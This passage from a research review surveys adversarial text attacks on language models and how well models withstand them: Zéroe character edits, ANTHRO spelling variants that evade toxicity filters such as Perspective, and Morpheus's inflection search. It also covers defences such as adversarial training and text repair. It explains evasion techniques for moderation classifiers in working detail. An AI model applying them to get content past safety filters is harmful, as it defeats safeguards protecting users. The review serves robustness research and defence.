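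| Visual | ṡuspëndeđ | Replace each letter with a look-alike with probability φ | People recognise similar-looking symbols |

Eger and Benz count nine attacks in their abstract but list ten in their catalogue. The extra one is probably full shuffle, since they include it only for completeness and doubt that people can read it.

They cite earlier research for the other abilities and run no reading test of their own. Some of that research supports their claims only loosely. Infants learn to find word boundaries in speech, before they can read, and the psychology paper cited for inner shuffling, Rayner and colleagues (2006), is titled "Raeding wrods with jubmled lettres: There is a cost".

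The phonetic attack uses two neural networks trained on a pronunciation dictionary. One converts a word's spelling into phonemes, the units of sound, and the other converts the phonemes back into letters. English often spells the same sound in several ways, so the result may differ from the original word. Some results also sounded quite different, so Eger and Benz added a filter. They trained a third network to place words in a 100-dimensional space where words with similar pronunciations lie close together, and the attack keeps a respelling only if it lies close enough to the original. They trained this network on word pairs in four classes, from identical to different in sound, with about 5,000 pairs in each class. The pairs included homophones such as "byte" and "bite" and internet slang such as "luv" for "love".

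Like VIPER's image-based space, the visual attack starts from 24 × 24 images, but it covers about 65,000 characters. A network learns to compress each image to 256 numbers and reconstruct it. Eger and Benz expect these numbers to capture a letter's overall shape, which readers rely on more than individual pixels. The attack replaces a letter with one of its 20 nearest neighbours in the compressed space.

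### What the attacks did to RoBERTa

Eger and Benz fine-tuned RoBERTa for three tasks. Tagging assigns one of 17 parts of speech to each word. Inference decides whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Toxicity detection assigns comments to classes such as threat or insult. Each cell gives the scores at p = 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8.

| Attack | Tagging accuracy (%) | Inference accuracy (%) | Toxicity AUC |
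| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 97 | 90 | 0.93 |
| Inner shuffle | 86 / 71 / 68 | 68 / 53 / 52 | 0.90 / 0.83 / 0.82 |
| Full shuffle | 82 / 58 / 40 | 70 / 46 / 38 | 0.90 / 0.83 / 0.74 |
| Intruders | 81 / 47 / 18 | 76 / 52 / 35 | 0.91 / 0.85 / 0.66 |
| Disemvowelling | 85 / 62 / 45 | 72 / 52 / 41 | 0.91 / 0.86 / 0.79 |
| Truncation | 89 / 77 / 75 | 80 / 73 / 72 | 0.90 / 0.84 / 0.83 |
| Segmentation | not run | 86 / 78 / 69 | 0.93 / 0.92 / 0.91 |
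| Keyboard typos | 85 / 62 / 41 | 77 / 60 / 44 | 0.92 / 0.88 / 0.84 |
| Natural typos | 85 / 65 / 50 | 78 / 66 / 56 | 0.92 / 0.91 / 0.90 |
| Phonetic | 91 / 89 / 89 | 87 / 85 / 83 | 0.93 / 0.92 / 0.91 |
| Visual | 81 / 48 / 22 | 53 / 35 / 34 | 0.86 / 0.64 / 0.48 |

Guessing scores about 16% in tagging, 33% in inference and 0.5 in toxicity detection. At p = 0.8, intruders and visual swaps lowered RoBERTa's scores close to these levels in tagging and inference, and visual swaps lowered its toxicity detection score to slightly below 0.5.

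Eger and Benz give two reasons why these attacks did the most harm. At high levels, the attacks change most of the characters in most words. They also introduce characters that RoBERTa handles poorly, so the tokenizer splits the text into many more pieces. This can push a text past the model's maximum length and cut off its end, which is more likely with long comments than with the short sentences of the inference test.

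The phonetic attack did the least harm because it changed so little. Many respellings were identical to the original word, and the filter rejected others. The attack's low ranking is therefore weak evidence of how well RoBERTa handles phonetic spelling.

Segmentation also had a mild effect, and Eger and Benz suggest that RoBERTa's subword tokenizer can partly restore the missing spaces. When Rusert and colleagues removed every space from offensive tweets, a BERT-based system that splits hashtags into words during preprocessing detected slightly more of the tweets than before. The detection rate of an ensemble of older networks without this step fell from 66% to zero.

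The same value of p changes different numbers of characters under different attacks. In a text of 20 six-letter words, the program selects 20p words, ignoring a small shortfall. Truncation removes one letter from each selected word, or 20p letters in total. The intruder attack inserts a symbol into each of a word's five gaps between letters with probability p, so it adds about 20p × 5p = 100p² symbols. The visual attack replaces each of the six letters with probability p, so it changes about 120p² letters.

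| | p = 0.2 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Letters removed by truncation | 4 | 10 | 16 |
| Symbols added by intruders | 4 | 25 | 64 |
| Letters replaced by visual swaps | 5 | 30 | 77 |

At p = 0.2, truncation and intruders make about the same number of edits. RoBERTa's tagging accuracy was 89% under truncation and 81% under intruders, and its inference accuracy was 80% and 76%. In toxicity detection, truncation did marginally more harm. At p = 0.8, intruders make four times as many edits as truncation, and tagging accuracy was 75% under truncation and 18% under intruders. Inserted symbols may be somewhat more harmful than missing endings, but much of the difference at high p comes from the number of edits. Eger and Benz reach a similar conclusion by plotting RoBERTa's scores against edit distance. The scores decline roughly linearly whatever the attack, so the amount of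 changed text matters most.

Visual swaps are an exception on the inference task. At p = 0.2 they change only about 5 of the 120 letters in the worked example, but they cut accuracy from 90% to 53%. No other attack took it below 68% at that level. Eger and Benz say that intruders are also especially effective at low levels, but on inference at p = 0.2, disemvowelling and both kinds of shuffling lowered accuracy more than intruders did.

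### Training on attacks and repairing the text

Adversarial training protected RoBERTa much better against attacks it had already encountered. Eger and Benz compared three kinds of training data, each containing all three attack levels. The table gives the average gain in percentage points of the clean score.

| Training data | Tagging | Inference | Toxicity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The attack used in the test | 16 | 20 | 12 |
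| A mixture of all the other attacks | 4 | 10 | 9 |
| One other attack | 1 | 3 | 7 |

A defender rarely knows in advance what an opponent will do, so the mixture is a fairer test than training matched to the attack. Its results vary. With intruders at p = 0.8, matched training raised tagging accuracy from 18% to 81%, while the mixture raised it only to 19%. On inference, the mixture raised accuracy from 35% to 61%. Visual swaps remained hard even with matched training, which raised tagging accuracy at p = 0.8 from 22% to only 31%.

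Training a model on one attack can make it less accurate under another. RoBERTa's tagging accuracy with intruders at p = 0.5 fell from 47% to 39% after training on fully shuffled words. Training on one attack that removes or replaces characters tended to protect against others that do so, and training on either kind of shuffling tended to protect against the other. Phonetic training helped mainly against phonetic attacks.

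The gains in toxicity detection partly reflect a classifier that is better even on clean text. Training on perturbed text raised the AUC on clean comments from 0.93 to about 0.97, an increase of roughly 4% of the original clean score. More than half of the 7-point gain from training on one other attack may therefore have little to do with resistance to attacks.

An alternative is to repair the text before the model processes it. Keller, Mackensen and Eger (2021), in *BERT-Defense*, found that an ordinary spell-checker did poorly on Zéroe, and so did an earlier correction model trained on simple typos. Their own method needs no training on the attacks. Given "A mn is drvng a cr", it works as follows:

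1. It computes the edit distance between each damaged word and the entries in BERT's dictionary, then gives each entry a probability proportional to e^(−distance). "Car" is one edit from "cr" and "cat" is two, so "car" starts out e, or about 2.7, times as likely.
2. It hides one word at a time and uses BERT to estimate which words fit the context. It multiplies these probabilities by those from the first step and moves on to another word, using the improved estimates as context.
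3. If the text could be divided into words in several ways, it uses GPT, an early generative model, to score the resulting sentences. It combines this score with the edit distances to choose one.

Another version uses knowledge of the attacks. For example, inserting a vowel into a word that has none counts as only 0.3 of an edit, and a dictionary word with the same letters as the damaged word counts as one edit away, however the letters are shuffled.

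Keller and colleagues compared the method with crowd workers who had seen three examples of the task. It restored sentences about as well as the workers, and sometimes better, which qualifies the claim that people can easily read all these attacks. However, they had modified the original Zéroe attacks, strengthening the phonetic one because they considered it too weak and replacing the visual one with VIPER's description-based attack. Restoring every word is also harder than understanding the text well enough to recognise, say, an insult.

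### Comparison with what people write

Eger and Benz argue that ordinary users who want to evade a filter would make low-level edits like theirs. Le, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Perturbations in the Wild*, tested whether several earlier attacks resemble real writing. They generated every variant that each attack could produce for more than 3,000 offensive words, then searched for these variants in 34 million online news comments. For five common offensive words they also searched Reddit, counting a variant only if at least 50 people had used it. The table gives the share of variants found.

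| Attack | News comments | Reddit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TextBugger | 7.1% | 51.6% |
| VIPER | 0.13% | 3.2% |
| DeepWordBug | 0.27% | 0% |
| ANTHRO | 55.7% | 82.4% |

ANTHRO is Le and colleagues' own attack, and the comparison favours it because it takes its variants from human writing, including Reddit posts and news comments. That advantage doesn't explain the low figures for the other attacks. Despite VIPER's low figure, people do seem to use look-alikes, but they prefer characters that are easy to type, as in "mor0ns", to accented letters from a Unicode table.

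Le and colleagues describe common writing habits that Zéroe does not include as separate attacks. People repeat letters ("diiirty"), split words with hyphens ("de-pres-sion"), and use capitals to bring out a second word ("democRATs"). Le and colleagues did not test Zéroe itself.

To collect such spellings, ANTHRO searches more than 18 million sentences for words that sound alike. It extends Soundex, an old method for indexing surnames by sound, which keeps the first letter of a name, drops the vowels and replaces the remaining consonants with digits. "Smith" and "Smyth" both become S530. The extended version also treats look-alikes such as "@" and "a" as equal and can keep more of the opening letters, which prevents some false matches. For a word w\*, the candidate set is

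G(w\*) = {w in the collection : code(w) = code(w\*) and distance(w, w\*) ≤ d}

where distance is the edit distance. The attack ranks the words of a text by TextBugger's method and replaces each in turn with the candidate that most lowers the score of the correct label, stopping when the model's answer changes.

These human spellings were harder to clean up than VIPER's. Without clean-up, VIPER succeeded on 99% to 100% of inputs against RoBERTa on three abuse-detection tasks. Removing accents cut this to between 5% and 17%. Against a version of BERT that removes accents by default, VIPER succeeded on at most 13%. When Le and colleagues combined accent removal, look-alike replacement and a neural spell-checker, TextBugger still succeeded on an average of 66% of inputs across both models, and ANTHRO on 74%.

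Crowd workers and professional annotators judged ANTHRO's texts better than TextBugger's at preserving the original meaning and more likely to have been written by a person. For example, ANTHRO's "gaarbage" looks like a typo, while TextBugger's "garage" is a different word.

Human-written spelling variants do much less harm when nobody selects them for their effect on the model. Le and colleagues report that Perspective's precision fell from 0.95 to 0.82 when they replaced half of each text at random with such variants, and to 0.12 under a search that could use candidates from both ANTHRO and TextBugger. The random test is closer to everyday writing, while the search resembles a determined user who keeps rewording a post until it gets through, although few people would try so many variants.

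Le and colleagues trained a classifier on the sound codes instead of the spelling, and ANTHRO succeeded against it only 2% to 15% of the time. When the attack could also use TextBugger's candidates, which often change a word's sound, its success rate rose to 86% on toxic comments and 92% on cyberbullying.

A spelling that someone has used online may not suit another sentence. Ye, Le and Lee (2023), in *NoisyHate*, inserted ANTHRO's variants into comments and asked crowd workers to compare each result with the clean version. The workers approved 78.4% of the 1,707 sentences that remained after an attention check. They approved 88.8% of those with capitals that spell a second word, but rejected more than 30% of those with missing letters or special characters. Zéroe relies heavily on the last two kinds of change.

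Ye and colleagues also show how quickly results for a commercial system go out of date. In an earlier study, changing "idiot" to "idiiot" in one comment lowered Perspective's toxicity score from 0.84 to 0.20. In 2022 the same altered comment scored 0.88, evidently because a newer version of the service could handle the misspelling, or at least that example.

Rusert and colleagues searched deleted posts for ways that people evade offensive-language classifiers. They collected 13 million deleted tweets and discarded those that existing classifiers flagged as offensive. They expected the remaining 8.5 million to include offensive posts that only users or moderators had caught. They adjusted a set of word embeddings to this collection and used each word's 20 nearest neighbours as possible replacements. The attacker queried a substitute classifier to decide which words to replace. The attacks,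 run with these embeddings and with ordinary Twitter embeddings, lowered other classifiers' detection rates by 11 to 46 percentage points, and half of the attacks lowered them by at least 24 points.

Some replacements are respellings and others are different words, such as "discusting" for "vile" and "phising" for "fake". Crowd workers found 70% of 50 altered tweets easy to read, compared with 74% of the originals, but thought only 62% of the altered tweets kept the full meaning. In one tweet, the attack changed the first word from "shut" to "walked". Readability alone is therefore a poor test of whether an altered text keeps its meaning.

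### Tests on newer models

No one seems to have published full Zéroe results for a large model from 2025 or 2026, but several recent tests use similar edits. *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations* (2025) examines code generation and mathematics. It attributes the models' robustness largely to implicit denoising, in which they partly undo the noise internally, but does not trace this ability to particular components or to the training process. Models that do this should outperform RoBERTa on Zéroe, at least when the context makes the intended word clear.

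*Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) reports that popular language models recognise many look-alike characters and substitute the intended ones. The paper's attack therefore shows a model candidate characters that people can read and keeps only those the model fails to identify. Most popular models, including Gemini, failed to identify one version of the digit "7"; context is of little help with a single digit. Unlike VIPER, this attack queries the model to choose its substitutes, so the results show that some look-alikes still fool models, but not how often an ordinary one would cause an error.

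Small models still do badly even when letters are replaced with look-alikes at random. *MIXAR* (2026) replaced letters at a rate of 0.1 in two English tests, one of missing-word prediction and one of simple reasoning. Models with conventional tokenizers kept 26% to 56% of their clean accuracy, while models that process text as images kept 54% to 83%. *Language Modelling with Pixels* (2022) found that an image-based model withstood most of Zéroe's attacks better than BERT, especially visual swaps in tagging.

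However, image input doesn't make a model read as people do. *Visible Yet Unreadable* (2025) tested leading vision-language models on images of Chinese idioms and English words. The models read clean images almost perfectly but did much worse on altered ones that people could still read. Unscrambling letters is also hard for a small model, whether the input is text or images. In *See the Text* (2025), the three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL restored 10.9% of scrambled words given as text, and a version adapted to read text as images restored 12.5%.

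*perturber* covers more of the habits found in human writing, including stretched spellings, phonetic slips, dropped vowels and look-alikes. It lists twelve cases, three for each of four perturbations, in which a plausible edit to a question changed a model's answer to a wrong one. The cases show that such failures still occur, but they were chosen as illustrations and cannot be used to estimate how common the failures are.

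## Attacks that change inflections

Tan and colleagues' Morpheus attack changes only the inflections of nouns, verbs and adjectives, keeping the lemma of each word and the word order. It produced the question "When are the suspended team schedule to returned?", which a spell-checker would leave unchanged because every word is correctly spelt.

### How Morpheus searches

Given a model f, a text x and its correct answer y, an ideal attack would find the altered text x′ with the highest loss:

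x′ = argmax L(y, f(x_c))

Here x_c stands for any version of x that the permitted inflections can produce. Morpheus approximates this with a greedy search:

1. Split the text into words and label each with its part of speech.
2. Go to the first noun, verb or adjective and find its lemma. For "scheduled", this is "schedule".
3. Generate the lemma's forms within the same part of speech: "schedule", "schedules", "scheduled" and "scheduling".
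4. Put each form into the sentence in turn, run the model and record the loss.
5. Keep the form with the highest loss, or the original word if no other form raises the loss.
6. Stop if the model's answer now scores zero on the task's own measure, such as F1. Otherwise go to the next eligible word, leaving the earlier changes in place.
7. If the model hasn't failed by the end of the sentence, go through the words again from last to first.

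A greedy search can get stuck because the most damaging change to the first word may rule out a better combination later. The last step starts from the other end, which leads to different early choices. TextAttack's recipe for the attack doesn't include this second pass.

The restriction in step 3 prevents some changes of meaning. In "There's a jumping duck", "duck" is a noun, so Morpheus can change it to "ducks" but not to "ducked". Without the restriction, the models lost about another 10% of their clean scores, but Tan and colleagues think this is because the edits changed the meaning and therefore the expected answers. The lookup tool, LemmInflect, uses general rules for words that aren't in its dictionary, so it can inflect even an invented verb such as "xxwatch".

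If each of five eligible words has four forms, counting the original, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 possible sentences. One greedy pass tests each form once, which takes about 5 × 4 = 20 queries. In the question about the suspended team, the number of forms varies:

| Word | Forms | Published version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| is | be, am, is, are, was, were, been, being | are |
| suspended | suspend, suspends, suspended, suspending | suspended |
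| team | team, teams | team |
| scheduled | schedule, schedules, scheduled, scheduling | schedule |
| return | return, returns, returned, returning | returned |

Multiplying these numbers gives 1,024 possible sentences, and adding them gives 22 queries per pass. (If the tagger labels "suspended" as an adjective, it has fewer forms.) Because each pass tries only about 2% of the possible sentences, a model that withstands the attack may still fail on a combination that Morpheus never tested.

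Step 4 uses the loss rather than F1 because F1 stays at 1 for most candidates and drops sharply for a few, so it can't be used to tell which of several apparently harmless changes brought the model closer to an error. For translation, the search uses the BLEU score of each output instead of the loss.

They also tried choosing the most damaging form of each word independently and then combining the choices. This can run faster because the program can test all the words in parallel, but it was weaker on question answering. It lowered SpanBERT's F1 on answerable questions from 88.52 to 74.38, while choosing the forms one after another lowered it to 69.47, so the effect of one inflection evidently depends on the others. The two versions were almost equally effective on translation.

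### Question answering and translation

The table compares Morpheus with a blind attack that gives every eligible word a random inflection. The question-answering scores are F1 on the answerable questions in SQuAD 2.0, and the translation scores are BLEU on 3,003 English news sentences translated into French. BiDAF is an older question-answering network that appears in two versions, one with GloVe embeddings, which are fixed for each word, and one with ELMo embeddings, which depend on context.

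| Model | Clean | Random | Morpheus | Relative decrease under Morpheus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GloVe-BiDAF | 78.67 | 74.00 | 53.94 | 31.4% |
| ELMo-BiDAF | 80.90 | 76.81 | 62.17 | 23.2% |
| BERT, trained on SQuAD 1.1 | 93.14 | 90.90 | 82.79 | 11.1% |
| SpanBERT, trained on SQuAD 1.1 | 91.88 | 91.61 | 82.86 | 9.8% |
| BERT, trained on SQuAD 2.0 | 81.19 | 74.13 | 57.47 | 29.2% |
| SpanBERT, trained on SQuAD 2.0 | 88.52 | 84.88 | 69.47 | 21.5% |
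| ConvS2S (translation) | 40.83 | 27.72 | 17.31 | 57.6% |
| Transformer-big (translation) | 43.16 | 30.41 | 20.57 | 52.3% |

Morpheus more than halved Transformer-big's BLEU score, but either the final score or the percentage decrease that Tan and colleagues give is wrong. They report a fall from 43.16 to 20.57, which is a decrease of 52.3%, but give the relative decrease as 56.25%, which would correspond to a final score of 18.88.

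Random inflections hardly affected some question-answering models but lowered both translation models' BLEU scores by about 30%. One likely reason is that a question-answering model can often find the right passage from the lemmas alone, while a translation model has to translate each word. BLEU also exaggerates the damage. If the attack changes a verb from past to present, a faithful French translation will also use the present, and its score will drop because the reference translation still uses the past.

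Some of the translation failures are unmistakable, however. In a sentence about an air strike in Syria, Morpheus changed "struck" to "strikes" and "Fox News" to "Foxes News". Transformer-big had translated the original correctly, but its new output was about President Nicolas Sarkozy travelling to the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The attack also made Transformer-big repeat the English input instead of translating it for 1.4% of the test sentences, and ConvS2S did the same for 3%. Tan and colleagues suggest that this happens because each system uses a single subword vocabulary for English and French, and can therefore output English subwords.

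### Why models that can decline to answer were more fragile

In SQuAD 1.1, every question has an answer in the passage. SQuAD 2.0 adds about 50,000 unanswerable questions, which the model has to recognise. Training on SQuAD 2.0 made BERT and SpanBERT much more fragile, even though the test used only answerable questions. BERT's relative decrease rose from 11.1% to 29.2%, and SpanBERT's from 9.8% to 21.5%.

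Tan and colleagues attribute this to how a model divides up the space of its internal representations. A model trained on SQuAD 1.1 divides the space among possible answers, so a slightly altered question can move some distance and still fall in the right region. Training on SQuAD 2.0 adds a "no answer" region between the others, which shrinks the regions for real answers and makes a small change more likely to push a question into "no answer".

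They did not test this conjecture, but their transfer results fit it. The questions that Morpheus built against the SQuAD 1.1 version of SpanBERT lowered that model's F1 by 9.8%. The same questions lowered the F1 of the SQuAD 2.0 version by 12.0%, although the search had never queried it. The SQuAD 2.0 version therefore seems more sensitive to inflection in general, not just at a few unusual weak points that the search found.

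Scoring probably accounts for part of the gap. A model that must choose some part of the passage may pick one that overlaps with the correct answer and get partial credit, while "no answer" to an answerable question scores zero. The relative decreases were smaller on answerable and unanswerable questions together, at 17.5% for BERT and 16.5% for SpanBERT. One would expect this if the attack mainly pushes models towards "no answer", which is correct for an unanswerable question.

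### Transfer between models

Tan and colleagues also tested whether questions altered to fool one model also fool another. The table shows the relative decrease in F1 on answerable questions, calculated from the published scores. "1.1" and "2.0" refer to the version of SQuAD used for training.

| Target | Random inflections | Built against GloVe-BiDAF | Built against BERT 1.1 | Built against SpanBERT 1.1 | Built against the target |
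| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GloVe-BiDAF | 5.9% | – | 9.3% | 9.2% | 31.4% |
| BERT 1.1 | 2.4% | 3.7% | – | 6.1% | 11.1% |
| SpanBERT 1.1 | 0.3% | 1.2% | 3.5% | – | 9.8% |
| BERT 2.0 | 8.7% | 11.1% | 14.2% | 13.7% | 29.2% |
| SpanBERT 2.0 | 4.1% | 7.4% | 9.5% | 12.0% | 21.5% |

Questions Morpheus had built against another model always did more damage than random inflections, even though the random attack redraws the inflection of every eligible word and Morpheus stops as soon as it succeeds. Some inflections therefore seem to harm many models. But these borrowed questions never did much more than half the damage of questions built against the target, and usually did less. Most of Morpheus's strength comes from fitting the edits to one model, so the attack is a better measure of that model's weaknesses than of how hard a sentence is for models generally.

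### Whether readers accept the altered sentences

Tan and colleagues chose 130 altered texts from each task, all of which had lowered a model's score by more than 50 points of F1 or 15 points of BLEU. They showed each text and its original to three crowd workers. The workers judged who could have written the altered text and how likely it was to mean the same as the original. One group was limited to native U.S. English speakers, whom the researchers selected with a survey and a fluency test. The other was open to experienced crowd workers of any background.

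| Judgement | U.S. natives, questions | U.S. natives, news | Unrestricted, questions | Unrestricted, news |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A native speaker could have written it | 11.6% | 25.6% | 22.8% | 32.6% |
| An experienced second-language speaker | 42.8% | 42.3% | 53.6% | 52.8% |
| A beginner | 31.8% | 23.3% | 17.2% | 10.3% |
| No human | 13.8% | 8.7% | 6.4% | 4.4% |
| Same meaning likely or highly likely | 73.3% | 81.0% | 70.0% | 74.6% |
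| Same meaning somewhat likely | 11.0% | 7.9% | 22.8% | 19.5% |
| Same meaning unlikely to some degree | 15.6% | 11.0% | 7.2% | 5.9% |

The paper's main claims are that about 95% of the texts could plausibly come from a person and that 92% probably keep their meaning. Both figures come from the unrestricted group. The first includes answers of "beginner", which the survey defined as someone who has only just started learning English, and the second includes answers of "somewhat likely". The U.S. natives attributed the text to a native or experienced second-language speaker in only 54% of judgements on the questions and 68% on the news sentences. Tan and colleagues suggest that non-native workers are more forgiving because they know such errors from their own language community. These workers may also be better judges of what learners write.

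Changes from "is" or "are" to "am" or "been" accounted for 48% of the implausible texts. An attacker could probably make the output more plausible by forbidding these changes, though no one has reported how much this would weaken the attack.

### Whether keeping the lemma keeps the meaning

Tan and colleagues argue that changing a word's inflection preserves the general meaning because the root stays the same. This is true of the question about Viking settlers that became "Who upon arrive give the original viking settler a common identities?" The sentence is ungrammatical, but the answer is still Rollo, so a model that answers "almost no foreign settlers" is wrong.

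English uses inflection to mark tense, number and degree, so changing an inflection can change the correct answer. Suppose a passage names a company's current director and her predecessor. Changing "Who leads the company?" to "Who led the company?" keeps the lemma and part of speech and satisfies every restriction in Morpheus, but the correct answer is now a different person. A model that answers the new question correctly would score zero against the old answer, and this would count as a successful attack. The search favours such edits because they greatly increase the loss of a model that is sensitive to tense.

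The published translation examples contain similar cases. Changing "Intersex children pose ethical dilemma" to "Intersex child posing ethical dilemma" turns a plural into a singular, and a good translation should do the same. Changing "According to Detroit News" to "Accorded to Detroit News" breaks a fixed phrase, and "Foxes News" is no longer the broadcaster's name. Transformer-big copied out the English in the first two cases, which is an error under any reading. But because the perturbations can change the meaning of the source, the drop in BLEU is an unreliable measure of how many real errors there were.

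The human ratings don't show how common the problem is for question answering. The workers judged whether two questions had the same meaning, but the definition of an adversarial example requires them to answer the altered question. *FLUKE* (Otmakhova, Truong et al., 2025), a set of tests that alter texts at several linguistic levels, uses a stricter check for classification tasks. Four annotators label each altered text without knowing the original label. If the correct label has changed, the model has to give the new one, and the researchers discard texts that the annotators can't label with confidence. The same procedure would show how many of Morpheus's successes are really correct answers to a changed question.

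### The argument from linguistic discrimination

Tan and colleagues developed Morpheus to support an argument about fairness. Developers train language models mostly on standard English, but speakers of African American Vernacular English may say "The folks was there", and speakers of Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore, may say "He want to see how we talk". A system that treats these speakers equally should give the same answer whichever inflections they use.

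In an article for Salesforce, where some of them worked, Tan and colleagues warn that people at best get frustrated and give up. At worst, they could lose access to essential services if a government makes them go through such a system to reach its offices. In the researchers' view, linguistic discrimination is often a form of racism, because linguistic minorities are often also ethnic minorities. They are especially worried about models that can decline to answer, because a person may be told that an answerable question has no answer.

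The experiments show that inflection can change a model's answer, but not how often this happens to real speakers. Tan and colleagues concede that Morpheus finds a model's weaknesses and does not reflect the real distribution of learners' errors. It also does not imitate dialects. "The folks was there" changes one verb in a predictable way, while Morpheus may change any noun, verb or adjective to whatever form most harms the model's performance.

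The random baseline is somewhat closer to ordinary use because it doesn't choose inflections for the harm they do to the model. It lowered SpanBERT's F1 by 0.3% or 4.1%, depending on the training data. But it gives a random form to every eligible word, which no speaker does, so it doesn't estimate the real effect either. Other researchers have sampled agreement errors from learners' essays or used attested dialect grammar, and these tests are more relevant to the argument about fairness.

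### Fine-tuning on weighted random inflections

Running Morpheus on a whole training set would take too long, so Tan and colleagues imitate its output without querying the model. They collect the altered texts that lowered a model's score and count how often each type of inflection occurs in them, for example plural nouns or verbs ending in "-ing". Then they go through the training data and give each eligible word a random form, weighted by these counts. If n_j is the count for form j, its probability is

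P(j) = n_j / (n_1 + … + n_m)

where m is the number of forms available for the word. Suppose the altered texts contain 300 "-ing" forms, 100 base forms, 50 past forms and 50 forms in "-s". The procedure then changes "scheduled" to "scheduling" with a probability of 60%.

The weights matter because Morpheus produces some inflections more often than others. Plural nouns and "-ing" forms, which were uncommon in the original questions, were among the forms whose frequency changed most in the altered questions. Tan and colleagues conjecture that the models fail when an inflection appears in a context where it was rare during training.

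They make four altered copies of each training example, add them to the originals, and fine-tune the existing model on the enlarged set. One pass through this set gives most of the benefit, although it involves as many examples as five passes through the original data. The table shows scores on clean text, on the altered texts from the original attack, and on new texts made by running Morpheus against the fine-tuned model.

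| Model | Training | Clean | Original attack | New attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SpanBERT, answerable questions | Before | 88.52 | 69.47 | – |
| | 1 epoch | 86.80 | 85.17 | 82.76 |
| | 4 epochs | 86.15 | 84.93 | 82.92 |
| SpanBERT, all questions | Before | 87.71 | 73.26 | – |
| | 1 epoch | 86.00 | 84.72 | 82.41 |
| | 4 epochs | 87.08 | 85.93 | 84.71 |
| Transformer-big | Before | 43.16 | 20.57 | – |
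| | 1 epoch | 39.84 | 31.79 | 31.43 |
| | 4 epochs | 40.60 | 31.99 | 30.82 |

The new attack is the fairer test because it lets the attacker adapt to the defence. After one epoch of fine-tuning, it lowered SpanBERT's F1 on answerable questions by 4.7%, compared with 21.5% before. For Transformer-big, the relative decrease was 21.1%, less than half the decrease before fine-tuning. However, the weights came from attacks on the same development and test texts that Tan and colleagues used for evaluation. The weights used only overall counts from those attacks, so the effect is probably small, but counts from separate texts would have avoided the overlap.

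According to the abstract, fine-tuning achieves this without sacrificing performance on clean data. This is roughly true for SpanBERT, which lost less than 2 points of F1. Transformer-big lost 3.3 points of BLEU after one epoch, or 7.7% of its clean score, and that loss would affect people who write standard English. Training on only part of the data to save effort made the loss larger. Clean BLEU fell to 30.90 with a random twentieth of the training set and to 36.59 with a quarter.

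Weighting the forms had mixed results. After one epoch, SpanBERT scored 85.17 on the attacked answerable questions with weights and 83.15 with equal probabilities for all forms. On all questions, it scored 84.72 with weights and 86.03 with equal probabilities. Equal probabilities also gave slightly smaller relative decreases in both cases. The weights seem to have made the model more likely to answer, which helps when an answer exists, but there is little sign that they made it more resistant to inflectional changes.

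Tan and colleagues compare their method to treating a symptom, because developers would have to repeat it for every task and dataset. Developers could instead run a grammar-correction system on the input first, which the researchers agree would probably help, but this requires a second model and would roughly double the computation needed for each answer. They worry that institutions with little money would rather accept worse service for minority users. Some of them later addressed the problem in the tokenizer with Base-Inflection Encoding, which separates a word's base form from its inflection.

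### Inflection changes in tests of code models

*Adversarial Attack Classification and Robustness Testing for Large Language Models for Code* (Liu, Foundjem and colleagues, 2025) tests inflection changes on six models that write computer programs. The models had to solve short Python problems from two collections, HumanEval and MBPP. Each problem has a function name, an English description and tests that the finished function must pass. One kind of edit changed inflections in the description, and another changed them in the function name, so that `has_close_elements` might become `had_close_element`. The edits came from ReCode, an existing toolkit, and did not depend on the model's responses, so the results are comparable in kind to Tan and colleagues' random baseline, not to Morpheus.

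The table gives the relative decrease in the share of problems solved. A negative number means the model solved more problems after the change.

| Model | HumanEval, description | HumanEval, name | MBPP, description | MBPP, name |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B | 9.5% | −1.1% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 88.9% | 22.2% | −6.4% | −11.1% |
| GPT-J 6B | 10.5% | 5.3% | 6.8% | 6.1% |
| CodeGen 2B, Python only | 0.0% | −2.4% | 1.0% | −0.3% |
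| CodeGen 2B, several languages | 8.7% | 0.0% | −3.2% | 2.2% |
| InCoder 1B | 11.8% | −11.8% | 4.8% | 0.0% |

The percentages for CodeLlama and InCoder are based on few problems. CodeLlama's 88.9% is a drop from about 9 solved problems to 1, out of the 164 in HumanEval, and InCoder's 11.8% is 2 problems out of 17. CodeLlama's low starting score probably reflects a formatting problem, because changing the indentation between tabs and spaces in another test raised the share of problems it solved from 19% to 56%.

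The figures for Llama 3 are more reliable because it solved more than half of the problems. On HumanEval, the reported rates imply that inflection changes in the description made it fail 13 problems it had solved and solve 4 it had failed. On MBPP, which has 974 problems, it lost 21 and gained 17. The losses and gains on MBPP nearly balance, as one would expect if the edits only changed answers that were already uncertain.

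On MBPP, replacing words in the description with synonyms was usually more harmful than changing their inflections. Synonym replacement made InCoder fail 79.2% of the problems it had solved, compared with 4.8% for inflection changes. For Llama 3, the figures were 7.9% and 0.7%. Synonym replacement is more likely to damage a technical description, since "list" and "string" have exact meanings in programming that their everyday synonyms lack. Putting the whole description into the past or future tense lowered Llama 3's score by at most 3.2% on either collection. Tense matters less here than in questions about history, because the required function is the same whether the description says it "returns" or "will return" a number.

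Liu and colleagues hand-checked a sample of about 380 altered problems that covered all their perturbations, and found that ReCode's edits generally preserved the meaning. The newest model they tested, Llama 3 8B, dates from 2024.

### Current generative models

No one appears to have published a test of Morpheus, or a comparable search over inflections, on a current general-purpose generative model. The closest tests make other changes. For example, *Same Meaning, Different Scores* rewords text using synonyms or different syntax. The morphological part of *FLUKE*, which covers GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 among others, replaces simple words with derived or compound ones, such as "new" with "brand-new".

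*Brittlebench* (2026) found that typos and spacing changes lowered accuracy by several points even for the largest models it tested, and that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 lost about as much as openly available models. An inflected form is usually less disruptive than a typo because it is a real word that the model has encountered many times. But Otmakhova and colleagues found that models were more brittle to fluent changes, such as those of syntax or style, than to corrupted spelling, and that larger models were more robust only to surface-level changes. Inflection changes a word's surface form and sometimes its grammatical meaning, so these results support conflicting predictions about its effect. The old figures for BERT and SpanBERT may not hold for current models, but scale may not have solved the problem either.

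## Attacks that use grammatical errors and sentence structure

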